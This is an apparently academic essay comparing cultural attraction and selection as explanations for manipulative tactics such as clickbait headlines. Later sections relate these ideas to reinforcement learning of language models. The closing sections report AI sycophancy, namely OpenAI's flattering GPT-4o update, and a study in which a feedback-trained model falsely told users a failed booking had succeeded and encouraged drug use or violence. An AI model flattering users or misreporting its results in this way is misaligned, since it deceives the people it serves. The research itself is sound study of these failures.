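Psychologists can rule out selection with a *transmission chain*, in which one person hears a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Each version is retold exactly once, so any steady trend must come from how people change the story. Nettle reports that the material often becomes unrecognisable within a few steps but changes in consistent directions. Chains have produced grammatical rules and some of the rhythms that recur in music around the world.

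The effect doesn't depend on language. In an experiment that Mercier describes, a baboon saw four squares light up on a 10-by-10 grid and had to touch them after they disappeared. The squares it touched, right or wrong, became the next baboon's pattern. Over many rounds, random patterns turned into compact shapes like Tetris pieces, because a baboon that made a mistake was likely to touch a square near one it had already touched.

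The best-known application to a real custom concerns bloodletting, for centuries one of the main medical treatments in the West. Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, compare three explanations for its success: that it worked, that famous ancient physicians recommended it, and that people find the idea naturally appealing. They searched a database of anthropological reports and found that many unrelated cultures practised bloodletting, for different complaints and with different methods. The influence of Western physicians can't explain all of these cases.

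They then ran three experiments with transmission chains in the United States, where people no longer practise bloodletting. In the first two, stories about it survived longer than stories about some other common treatments, and the variants that did best were also the most successful worldwide. In the third, as Mercier recounts it, the original story was about a man in an Amazonian tribe who has a headache, accidentally cuts himself on a stone and feels better the next day. After several retellings, the man in some chains cut himself on purpose to cure his headache. The experiment involved no real patients or doctors, so recoveries and fees couldn't have favoured the new version.

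The experiments show how the idea could keep arising, but not how much this contributed to its long success in Europe. Universal appeal also can't explain by itself why Western doctors abandoned bloodletting. *The Open Body Closed*, a study of its abandonment in Sweden, finds problems with the view that 19th-century treatments served to reinforce social and moral norms. Attraction theorists can reasonably reply that the same form may be an attractor in one population and not in another. But they then have to say what changed, because otherwise the theory could fit any outcome.

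*Cognitive attraction and online misinformation* (Acerbi, 2019) examined similar appeals in false news. The sample was ten prominent articles from the home page of each of 26 websites known for hoaxes. Of the 260 articles, 49% were negative in tone and 9% were positive. Acerbi also looked for seven features thought to make stories attractive, and 86% of the articles had at least one. Half contained gossip or other striking social information, 48% involved celebrities, 28% described threats, 17% had sexual content and 15% had something disgusting.

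These figures are hard to interpret because Acerbi didn't compare the articles with accurate news. Most of the "celebrities" were well-known politicians, who also appear often in ordinary newspapers. The figures also don't separate attraction from selection. Acerbi points out that writers may deliberately make false stories appealing, or that websites with dull stories may get few visitors and disappear, which would be selection. Some of the home pages featured their most viewed articles, so readers' choices had already affected his sample.

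Bak and Weed (2025), in *Sharing, commenting, and reacting to Danish misinformation*, measured how people responded to such features. In 356 misleading Facebook posts, images and videos were the strongest predictors of shares, comments and reactions. Positive or negative emotion and references to social groups also increased the response. Social information and threats, two of the most common features in Acerbi's sample, reduced it. The samples come from different countries and kinds of publication, so the comparison is loose. But a feature can evidently be common in false stories without helping them spread, and writers' own habits are then a plausible explanation for why it is common.

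### The selectionist reply

Supporters of selection accept that people transform what they pass on. In 2002 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued, in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, that strong attractors can make selection models more accurate. If nearly every retelling ends up at one of a few forms, those forms behave like separate types. Even a weak preference for one form can then determine which becomes common, although nobody copies anything exactly. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* argues that the differences between learning and genetic copying rule out selection only if selection requires copying as exact as that of genes.

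For headlines, the strength of this reply depends on how often writers switch from one form to the other. Suppose that in each round they turn only one withholding headline in 500 into a plain one, and one plain headline in 2,000 into a withholding one. Rewriting alone would leave 20% of headlines withholding. If withholding headlines also drew 5% more clicks, and publishers filled places in proportion to clicks, the share would settle at about 96%. In the earlier example, where writers change 20% of plain headlines in every round, the same 5% advantage would raise the final share only from 80% to 82%. Selection can easily outweigh rare changes, but it has little effect if writers remake much of the material every round.

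In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) answers critics of the theory by arguing that transmission relies less on imitation or teaching than on abilities such as arguing, communicating and deciding whom to trust, which may not have the function of reproducing ideas faithfully. If he is right, ideas should normally change a lot as they spread. This still needs checking for each kind of tactic, because a web designer who pastes in a competitor's code reproduces it perfectly without any special ability to imitate.

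Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* notes that Claidière and colleagues extend attraction to all cultural change, including change by selection. By that definition, a headline form that wins every A/B test is also an attractor. A narrower definition is that people transform things in similar directions. This is more useful for explaining tactics because it leaves open whether results played any part in a tactic's spread.

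There is good evidence that both processes operate. Nettle describes experiments by Eriksson and Coultas in which people preferred to read the more disgusting stories and also favoured disgusting content when they retold stories they had been given. Mercier reports a similar pattern in portraits. In 16th-century Europe and in Korea, painters increasingly showed people looking straight at the viewer, and modern art books tend to pick portraits of that kind. The editors' choices are a form of selection. The painters may have been following their own sense of a good portrait, or their customers' tastes.

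### What becomes of the function

Premise 3 of the argument for functions was that people copied earlier tactics because those tactics had a certain effect. This is false in the rewriting example. Withholding headlines come to fill 80% of places, but they would have done so even if none had ever drawn an extra click. So on Millikan's theory, neither drawing clicks nor exploiting curiosity is their direct function.

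Withholding headlines can still have ancestors. Once their share has levelled off, 95% of them come from other withholding headlines and 5% from plain ones. A historian could trace a long line of teases, each modelled on the one before. That ancestry would show that people reproduced the form but not why, so it wouldn't establish that the form had been selected for its effect on readers.

Teasing headlines may be effective without being common for that reason. A writer who turns a plain headline into a tease because she finds it more interesting may be responding to the same curiosity that makes readers click. That curiosity would then explain both why the form is common and why it works. Pepp and colleagues' condition for manipulation requires that a headline's tendency to influence readers help explain why the headline is there. A tease that a writer produced only to please herself fails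 that condition, even if some readers can't resist it.

A writer may also imagine how readers will react. Claidière and colleagues give the example of fishermen, who improve their hooks partly by trial and error and partly by thinking about what a different shape would do. Similarly, a tease that a writer adds to attract clicks gets a derived function from her intention, regardless of what happened to earlier teases.

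Attraction can produce things that seem designed even though nobody intended them and they have no history of success. Claidière and colleagues suggest that this happens when evolved abilities shape culture into forms that suit those abilities, as people's sensitivity to eye contact may have done with portraits. The resulting things don't necessarily inherit a function from those abilities. Curiosity presumably evolved because it led our ancestors to learn useful things, but a headline that makes people curious enough to waste an afternoon doesn't get the function of wasting afternoons from that history.

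Origgi and Sperber's *direct cultural function* covers writers who absorbed a style from headlines that had done well, even if they copied none of them, but not writers who would still have arrived at that style if those headlines had failed.

A habit can also gain a function later. Attraction may lead writers to produce teasing headlines out of habit. If their publisher then starts testing headlines and keeps the teases because they win the tests, selection explains why the tactic stayed.

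### Which market cases fit which account

Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, argues that cultural cases differ greatly in how closely they resemble genetic evolution. Market cases differ in this way too. Yahoo's old headline system closely resembled genetic evolution in one respect, because it displayed the winning headline unchanged and nobody had a chance to rebuild it. A countdown timer that shops install from the same software company is also identical in every shop. These timers may spread through selection, or simply because the company has good salespeople, but shop owners have no opportunity to reshape them from memory.

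National Cash Register kept its salesmen from reconstructing the pitch in their own way by making them memorize a script. Claidière and colleagues mention rote learning as a rare exception to their claim that people normally transform what they learn. A sales technique passed on by word of mouth is much more open to change. A trainee who remembers only that the seller "made the offer better" will reconstruct the rest, and may well end up with what sounds to him like ordinary bargaining. The hundred designers who independently hid the "reject" button are a purer case of attraction, since their shared sense of neatness led them to the same design.

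Both processes shape tested headlines, at different stages. An A/B test selects only among the variants that writers submit, so if the writers share a habit, the test can't select for or against it. If 90% of draft headlines withhold the key fact and each test compares four drafts chosen at random, all four will withhold it in 66% of the tests. Those tests may improve the wording, but they can't be the reason the site's headlines withhold facts. At Upworthy, whose tests had no plain control headlines, much of the house style may have formed before any reader saw it.

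Tests can also work against writers' habits. Upworthy's tests would have restrained writers who teased too vaguely. At the Washington Post, simple headlines did better in tests, though journalists had no special liking for them. When a form that writers don't favour becomes common after testing begins, selection is the more likely explanation. Journalists also tended to lengthen print headlines for the web even though this gained no clicks, which looks like attraction.

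The spread of negative words is harder to explain. They had a small advantage in Upworthy's tests, which could have made them more common, but Nettle's and Acerbi's reviews of experiments both suggest that people also favour unpleasant material when they remember and retell stories. A newsroom could therefore publish many negative headlines because readers choose them, because writers favour them, or both.

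### Telling the two apart

A rising trend isn't enough to show selection. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. Songs became simpler in all three of his scenarios. In the first, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they learned. In the third, they preferred singers with complicated songs but forgot so many details that songs became simpler anyway. The three trends look almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first, was absent in the second and opposed it in the third.

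Levelling off isn't decisive either, since selection can also stop short of 100% if readers tire of a form.

A publisher that kept every draft could better separate the effect of writing from the effect of testing. Suppose 50% of last month's published headlines withheld the key fact, compared with 56% of this month's drafts and 60% of the drafts that won their tests. Six points of the rise would then have come from the writing stage and four from the tests. Neither the study of 40 million news headlines nor Upworthy's archive allows this comparison, because both omit the drafts that staff rejected before any test.

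The six points from the writing stage might still be due to selection, if writers drafted more teases because they had seen teases win. The publisher could check by hiding the test results from a randomly chosen half of its writers for several months. If those writers drifted towards teases as fast as the others, the results wouldn't be causing the drift. A cheaper test would be a transmission chain, in which researchers give writers plain headlines to rewrite and pass the new versions on to other writers, without ever mentioning clicks.

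Changing the reward would be another good test. If a headline form depends on selection for clicks, it should decline when a publisher starts choosing headlines by reading time or return visits, provided the form does worse on the new metric. If it depends on writers' habits, it should keep reappearing in their drafts. Facebook changed the reward when it demoted clickbait, and comparing drafts from before and after could show how quickly writers stopped proposing teases.

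Finding out which earlier headlines influenced each new one would be harder. Nettle warns that if a song draws a little on nearly every song the singer has heard, it no longer makes sense to speak of its ancestors or count their descendants. The same is true of a headline by a writer who has spent years reading headlines. Copied code, templates and memorised scripts are easier to trace, so claims that selection gave a tactic its function will be easiest to check in those cases.

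## How gradient descent differs from testing and copying

A developer who trains an AI model can record every example, every reward and every change to the model. Nobody has such records for a writer who picked up a style from years of reading headlines, so a model's habits are in principle easier to trace. But training changes a single model a little at a time, without the copying of successful tactics that happens in a market.

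### Two ways to update a model

Training changes a language model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it contains. Together, the weights determine how likely each *token* (a word or part of a word) is to follow a given piece of text.

In *supervised learning*, the developer supplies an input x and the correct output y. Let θ stand for all the weights and p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to y. Each update is then

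θ ← θ + η ∇ log p(y | x)

For each weight, the *gradient*, ∇ log p(y | x), gives the rate at which the log-probability of the correct output would rise if that weight increased slightly. The update moves each weight in the direction that makes the correct output more likely, and it moves the most influential weights furthest. The *learning rate*, η, scales these changes. This is gradient descent on the error −log p(y | x).

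*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) gives the example of AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by training on labelled pictures. Language models first learn to predict text in much the same way, where the correct answer is the next word of something a person wrote.

In *reinforcement learning*, nobody supplies a correct answer. The model produces an output at random, according to its own probabilities, and a person or program gives it a reward R. The simplest update, known as REINFORCE, is

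θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

Here y is the model's own output, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. The update makes y more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if its reward is below b.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes a popular version that averages over several responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes four headlines for a story and only one gets a click, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The baseline for each headline is the average reward of the other three, so R − b is 1 for the clicked headline and −1/3 for each of the others. Training then makes the clicked headline more likely and the others less likely.

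### Comparing training with market testing

The two processes differ on six points:

| | Testing and copying | Training with rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of variation | Writers, designers, software and accidents | The model's own random choices |
| Population | Rival variants and rival firms | One set of weights that produces many responses |
| Copying | People copy the winners | The same weights stay and change |
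| Credit | Goes to the whole variant | Reaches each token and each weight |
| Spread to new cases | Through people who learn from winners | Through weights that many behaviours share |
| What people can inspect | Variants and results | Also every weight, though few have an obvious meaning |

An A/B test affects what writers propose next only if they hear the result. In REINFORCE, the model that gets the reward also writes the next batch, so a tactic that earns clicks turns up more often among the new variants. Neither process can reward something that never appears, so a test can't select clickbait if the editor submits only plain headlines. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) shows that a model which always gives the same wrong answer, and so always gets a reward of zero, has no gradient to move it away from that answer. Language models seldom get this stuck, because they have already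 learned a huge range of behaviour from human text. Much of the variation in training therefore comes from human writers, including those who wrote clickbait.

Training is mathematically close to selection, even though it has no population. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives both from the Price equation. The equation's selection term is the variance of a trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against that trait. In the earlier headline example, the variance was 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the slope was about 0.42, which gives the same ten-point rise. In a population of models whose weights differ slightly, the slope becomes the gradient at a single point as the differences shrink towards zero, and the equation then describes one model whose performance is improving.

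Grimmer proves in *Direct From Darwin* (2026) that gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population if a programmer adds the right kind of random noise, which corresponds to genetic drift. For Adam, a more elaborate method that developers often use, the programmer must also change the term that carries over momentum from earlier steps.

These results are a good answer to the objection that training can't resemble selection because it has no population, but they don't show that a population existed. Frank calls his law a notational way of dividing change into parts, and developers don't normally add Grimmer's noise. A function in Millikan's or Garson's sense depends on what really happened, and the imaginary models never competed. The responses a model writes during training are better candidates for real competitors. Their probabilities add up to one, so one response can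 become more likely only if others become less likely.

However, those responses aren't copied to make later ones. After the update, a rewarded headline plays no further part in training, and later headlines come from the altered weights, much as Yahoo's displays all came from one stored text. People do copy whole models by duplicating files, but that reproduces all of a model's behavior, including behavior that was never rewarded.

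Training can assign credit more finely than a market test. REINFORCE at first gives every token in a response the same credit, so a pointless word in a successful headline gets as much credit as the word that drew the click. Over many responses this evens out, because the pointless word also appears in failed ones. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, under simple assumptions, a token's credit is the change it makes to the probability of success. If a half-written headline has a 40% chance of winning a reward and the word "she" raises this to 55%, the word's credit is 0.15. National Cash Register would have needed thousands of recorded sales calls to measure the effect of one sentence this way.

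The gradient also gives each weight its own adjustment, based on how much the weight affected the probability of producing the response, not on whether it helped the response succeed. If a headline gets a click by luck, the update still strengthens everything that made the headline likely.

A publisher can see its headlines and their click rates, but it cannot read the minds of its readers or of the rivals who copied it. A model's developer can look up any weight at any stage of training. She can also retrain the model from the same starting point with a different reward to see whether a tactic still appears, whereas nobody can rerun the history of clickbait. But nobody wrote the weights by hand, and finding which ones produce a tactic can be very hard, so it is often easier to read what the model writes.

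### How much information a test provides

After an A/B test of a single change, the firm either adopts the change or drops it. That result carries at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Testing a chatbot update on users can look like a small-scale version of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline, because in both cases only success leads to a change.

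The resemblance is real as far as the counting goes. If a response succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail reward is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, when half of the responses succeed, and only 0.54 bits when one in eight succeeds. The same formula applies to A/B tests. Airbnb's 250 search experiments, about 8% of which succeeded, would have yielded roughly 0.4 bits each, or 100 bits in total over a year and a half.

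A test with more variants can provide more information. Choosing one of 25 headlines gives at most log₂ 25 = 4.6 bits. Upworthy's tests compared about 4.6 combinations of headline and image on average, so picking the winners of all 32,487 tests gives at most about 72,000 bits. An editor who also studies the click rates can learn more, because they show how far each winner was ahead.

Graded rewards have the same advantage over pass-or-fail ones. In an experiment in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to draw boxes around objects in pictures. Some received a score for how closely each box fitted, and others received only a pass or fail based on a fixed threshold. All did about equally well by the easiest standard, but those with pass-or-fail rewards fell behind on standards stricter than their threshold. Giving them more attempts didn't help, because the reward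 didn't distinguish a barely acceptable box from a nearly perfect one.

Counting bits doesn't capture two differences between A/B tests and REINFORCE. An A/B test compares the product with and without a proposed change. REINFORCE evaluates a response from the current model, then changes the model without checking that the new version is better. Developers may compare finished versions afterwards, as Meta did when it chose an earlier version of AdLlama, and that step is much more like an A/B test.

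The other difference is that a test only accepts or rejects a change that somebody has already proposed. If 25 headlines compete and one wins, the result doesn't specify how to write a 26th. A policy gradient update, such as REINFORCE, also sets the direction of the change. A one-bit reward is enough for this, because the direction is computed from the model's weights and the response it has just written. The reward only determines how far to move, if at all, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. One success can therefore adjust each of several billion weights by a different amount.

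Reinforcement learning still receives far less information than supervised learning, which gets some from every token. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training a model on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the training supplied at most 320,000 bits. The researchers found that adjusting a small add-on with about three million numbers worked as well as adjusting all eight billion in the full model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned to reason through rewards, received at most 5.3 million bits, also counting one per attempt.

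So few bits can change a model a great deal because it already has most of the abilities it needs. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that the rewards are also unusually well targeted. Predicting text yields a lot of information, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, whereas a reward concerns only success at the task. The blog post describes this idea as speculative, but it fits the result with the small add-on and also explains why rewards alone couldn't teach a model English.

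The number of bits is therefore a poor predictor of how manipulative the outcome will be. If a salesman knows an honest pitch and a dishonest one, a manager needs only one bit to tell him which to use.

### Where training and selection coincide

Suppose a model chooses from a fixed list of responses, and each response i has its own adjustable score zᵢ. The *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities:

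pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

If rᵢ is the average reward for response i and r̄ is the average over all responses, the ordinary policy gradient changes each score in proportion to pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). A common response therefore gets a bigger push than a rare one with the same reward. The *natural* policy gradient corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not the scores. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the result for the general case, which for a fixed list becomes

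new pᵢ = pᵢ e^(ηrᵢ) / (p₁e^(ηr₁) + p₂e^(ηr₂) + …)

For very small steps, each probability changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), so a response becomes more common exactly when it does better than average. This is a standard form of the *replicator equation*, which describes how types spread in a population when they reproduce according to their fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) makes the same connection.

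In the earlier headline example, training can change a single model in the same way that copying changed a whole population of headlines. Suppose the model starts with 40% withholding headlines and the click rates are again 1.5% and 1.0%, a gap of 0.005. With a learning rate of 81, each step multiplies the odds of a withholding headline by e^(81 × 0.005) = 1.5. The share of withholding headlines rises to 50%, 60% and then 69%, just as it did when publishers filled places in proportion to clicks.

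The ordinary gradient matches selection only approximately. Suppose we set the learning rates so that both methods are equally fast when half the headlines withhold information. A tactic that starts in one headline out of a hundred then takes about 70 steps to reach half of them with the ordinary gradient, but only twelve with selection. Rare tactics spread slowly at first under the ordinary gradient because the model seldom tries them, and each score's effect on the model depends on how often it tries the tactic.

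The ordinary gradient can also favour one response over another that is equally good. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that if two responses tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start keeps growing relative to the other. For example, suppose a model writes one kind of tease 30% of the time, an equally successful kind 10% of the time, and plain headlines the rest of the time. When plain headlines have fallen to 11%, the first tease is at 79% and the second is still at about 10%. Under selection, the two teases would have kept their three-to-one ratio and reached 67% and 22%. The first tease's extra gain comes from its head start and isn't evidence that readers preferred it.

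### Why shared weights break the match

Real models compute the scores of all responses from the same weights instead of storing each score separately, so an update for one response changes the scores of others. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* handles this by multiplying each response's advantage over the average by the gradient of its score. Two responses affect each other to the extent that their scores depend on the same weights in the same way.

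Suppose a model writes three kinds of headline, and that any push to one kind of tease moves the other half as far. The rewards are in arbitrary units, measured from the average:

| Headline | Share | Reward | Change in score if separate | Change in score if shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tease about an ending | 40% | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Tease about a health scare | 20% | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
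| Plain summary | 40% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The health-scare tease did worse than average, so with separate scores it would fall from 20% of headlines to 17.5%. With shared weights it rises slightly, to 20.3%. A useless feature such as length can spread in a market if it occurs in the same headlines as a useful one. In a model, it can spread even if the two never occur in the same headline, as long as they depend on the same weights.

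Writers also generalise. An editor who sees one teasing headline win a test may start writing them for every story. But her later headlines are usually tested too, whereas a model can carry a habit into situations where nobody rewards or penalises it.

In a small demonstration, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions under two names. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. At first it used each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A and did nothing with the others. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, though the questions were the same.

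The name the model gave and its answers to the second set of questions changed, although the reward depended on neither, because the model already had two complete ways of behaving and the reward favoured one of them. The researchers designed the model to fail like this, so their result shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Ordinary models don't state a name in every answer, and the researchers had to make this one do so to see which way of behaving it was using.

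### Whether training gives a model's habits functions

Butlin thinks that training does confer functions. On his account, a feature's function is to do whatever caused selection or learning to *stabilise* it. For example, AlexNet develops patterns of internal activity that correspond to pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve the weights through which those patterns lead to the answer "panda", because that answer is correct. Gradient descent may adjust nearly every weight at every step, so "preserve" is a loose description. But Butlin also counts dispositions as features, and a disposition to produce that answer can become more stable while the weights behind it keep changing.

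Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. He has no general rule for excluding such cases. Like the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he counts learning from feedback as a source of functions because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about certain results. He adds that methods of learning have functions too, which come from evolution or from designers. That distinguishes training from the leaking hose, and from the machine in the earlier section that happened to duplicate smooth ball bearings.

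The kind of training affects which functions a model's habit gets. A model that learns to write teasing headlines by predicting old ones gets feedback only on whether it matched the text, so on Butlin's account the habit's function would be to match the text. If a reward for clicks later strengthens the habit, drawing clicks becomes part of why the model has it. Some of the old headlines may already have had the function of drawing clicks, because publishers copied them for that reason. The model reproduces the form because it is common in the text, and it may be common there because it drew clicks. This is close to what Origgi and Sperber call a direct cultural function, although they had human learners in mind.

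Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning can give a system *goals* as well as functions. To have a goal, a system must learn to produce outputs because of how they affect what happens next. He describes a program that learned to play Atari video games by estimating the value of each move. After each move it adjusts its estimate by a fraction of

reward + γ × (value of the best next move) − (current estimate)

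where γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move earns no points but leads to a position worth 10, γ is 0.9 and the current estimate is 4. The result is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the program will value the move more highly in future. A system could learn the foot-in-the-door technique in this way, since the small request raises no money but makes a large donation more likely.

By this standard, bandit software like Yahoo's has no goals, because its choice of headline doesn't change the situation it faces next. A model that earns a reward for a single advertisement is harder to classify. It is solving a bandit problem if its output is the whole advertisement, but if it outputs one word at a time, the early words affect what it can write later, and the reward may teach it to choose them for that effect. The case that a model has a goal is stronger if the reward depends on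 a whole conversation, because each reply influences what the user says next.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also think that learning may be enough to confer functions. They are less sure that training involves selection, except in the sense that people make many choices when they design any artifact. They call predicting the next token a language model's *proximate* function, as distinct from *ultimate* functions that concern the world. Developers often have people rank a model's responses by standards such as truthfulness, then reward the model for responses that people would rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model trained this way acquires the function of producing true statements, and fails to perform it when it says something false.

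Their conclusion needs the same check as the countdown timer. People reward statements they *believe* are true, so a convincing falsehood can earn as much reward as a fact. Truth explains much of the model's success if people can check the facts. Otherwise, the model's function may be only to produce statements people accept, some of which may succeed by misleading them.

All these accounts are based on a model's history. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers have no beliefs about how the parts work.

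*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* offers a way around this problem. A system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A part's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that survived in the sea, so the minerals' function was to form plates.

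On this view, an innocent intention can give an unplanned tactic a manipulative function. Suppose a company uses a model to write advertisements that attract clicks, and part of the model attracts them by frightening readers. Frightening readers is then that part's function, though nobody at the company has thought of it. If a charity used the same model only to inform people accurately, that part would not have this function and might count as a fault.

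A drawback of the proposal is that it gives functions to accidents. The loose nut that happened to correct an engine's valve contributes to what people use the engine for, so correcting the valve would be its function as soon as it landed there. Supporters can reply that researchers who examine a model's internal workings mostly want to predict how it will fail in its present use, and its past matters less for that. This gives engineers a good reason to adopt deployment functions, but someone who wants to know why the frightening language is there still has to look at how the model was trained.

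### Which differences matter for function

On the historical accounts, where a variant came from doesn't affect whether it has a function. A model may produce a tease at random, or a writer may work on one all morning, and either can survive because it draws clicks. Weights that are difficult to interpret make a habit's function harder to establish, but they don't affect whether it has one.

The absence of copying matters more. A habit in a trained model is not copied from an earlier one, so on Millikan's theory it lacks a direct function unless it continues a human lineage. It can still have a derived function, because developers use training to produce whatever behaviour earns the reward. If training does this by strengthening a tease, the tease's function is to earn the reward. On Garson's theory, responses that compete for probability could count as rivals for a shared resource, but he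 had separate items in mind, and a model's rival habits may depend on the same weights.

Gradient descent assigns credit more finely than testing and copying do, so smaller parts of a tactic can have functions. Unlike the lines of National Cash Register's fixed script, a model's words keep varying during training, so a single word can become more common because of what it does.

Shared weights are the biggest problem for historical accounts, because they allow a habit to spread without any success of its own. The health-scare tease became more common even though it drew fewer clicks than average, so drawing clicks can't be its function, though it may be the function of the broader habit of teasing. A firm that keeps a headline because it won a test can see from the test record what the headline achieved, but a developer who finds a manipulative habit in a trained model first has to find out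 whether the habit was itself rewarded or only shares weights with one that was.

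## Chatbots and language models shaped by approval, sales and return visits

A chatbot may manipulate people because training or testing favoured behaviour that users responded well to, because somebody told it to or wrote the words for it, or because it learned to from human text. Carroll and colleagues point out that novels contain examples of manipulation, and that developers can find these hard to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. These causes can also combine, since a reward can strengthen a habit that a model first learned from a novel.

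### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made such updates. Staff tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in one model. The model first learned from examples of ideal responses, then went through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

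OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT with slightly different recipes, according to the New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). They A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety on some of ChatGPT's users. The clear winner was a version that staff came to call HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

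The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday the company decided to withdraw HH, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

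### What the training did and what the test did

Training made HH sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people or agreed with them to please them. OpenAI's teams found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company also reported that several changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody had told the model to flatter users, and OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it, so selection explains the change better than instruction does. The model had presumably learned to flatter from human text, but imitation doesn't explain why it suddenly did so much more.

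OpenAI used the A/B test to choose HH from the finalists, and the results gave it a reason to release HH despite the staff's doubts. The test also made daily return visits a factor in the selection, though neither account lists them among the training rewards.

To measure how much training and the test each contributed, we would need to know how often each finalist flattered people. Suppose the old version flattered people in 10% of its replies, and five finalists did in 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% and 30%. The finalists' average is 18%, so training added eight percentage points, and choosing the most flattering finalist added another twelve. If all five had been at 30%, the test would have made no difference. Neither account gives such figures, and OpenAI may not have known them either, because its launch process had no sycophancy test.

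Measuring return visits may not protect people from a chatbot that flatters them, because the flattery may be why they come back. It seemed a more promising safeguard in cases like the Bing bug, because people who feel cheated tend to stay away. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help if people tire of flattery, but not if they come to depend on it.

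The accounts differ on whether the flattery was unplanned. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The flattery was unplanned if the people who approved the release knew only that HH felt off. If they had read the Slack discussion and understood why users liked HH, it counts as planned, though disowned.

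The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI selected it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and the flattery came with those abilities. By then the flattery was hardly unforeseen, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described the "last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

### Training on thumbs-up

A developer can use the same approval scores to train a model or to choose among its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the two, defining sycophancy more narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. Suppose one answer in five endorses the user's mistake, and these answers always score highest. If software generates four answers and shows the best, the user will see an endorsement 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Training can have the same effect. If endorsements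 score one point higher than other answers, training multiplies their odds by e^β, where β measures how strongly it pushes the model towards high scores. When β is 1.75, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.44, so 59% of answers endorse the mistake.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model from Meta that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards conversations that received a thumbs-up and away from those that received a thumbs-down.

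In one setting, the model had to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the problem, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for them.

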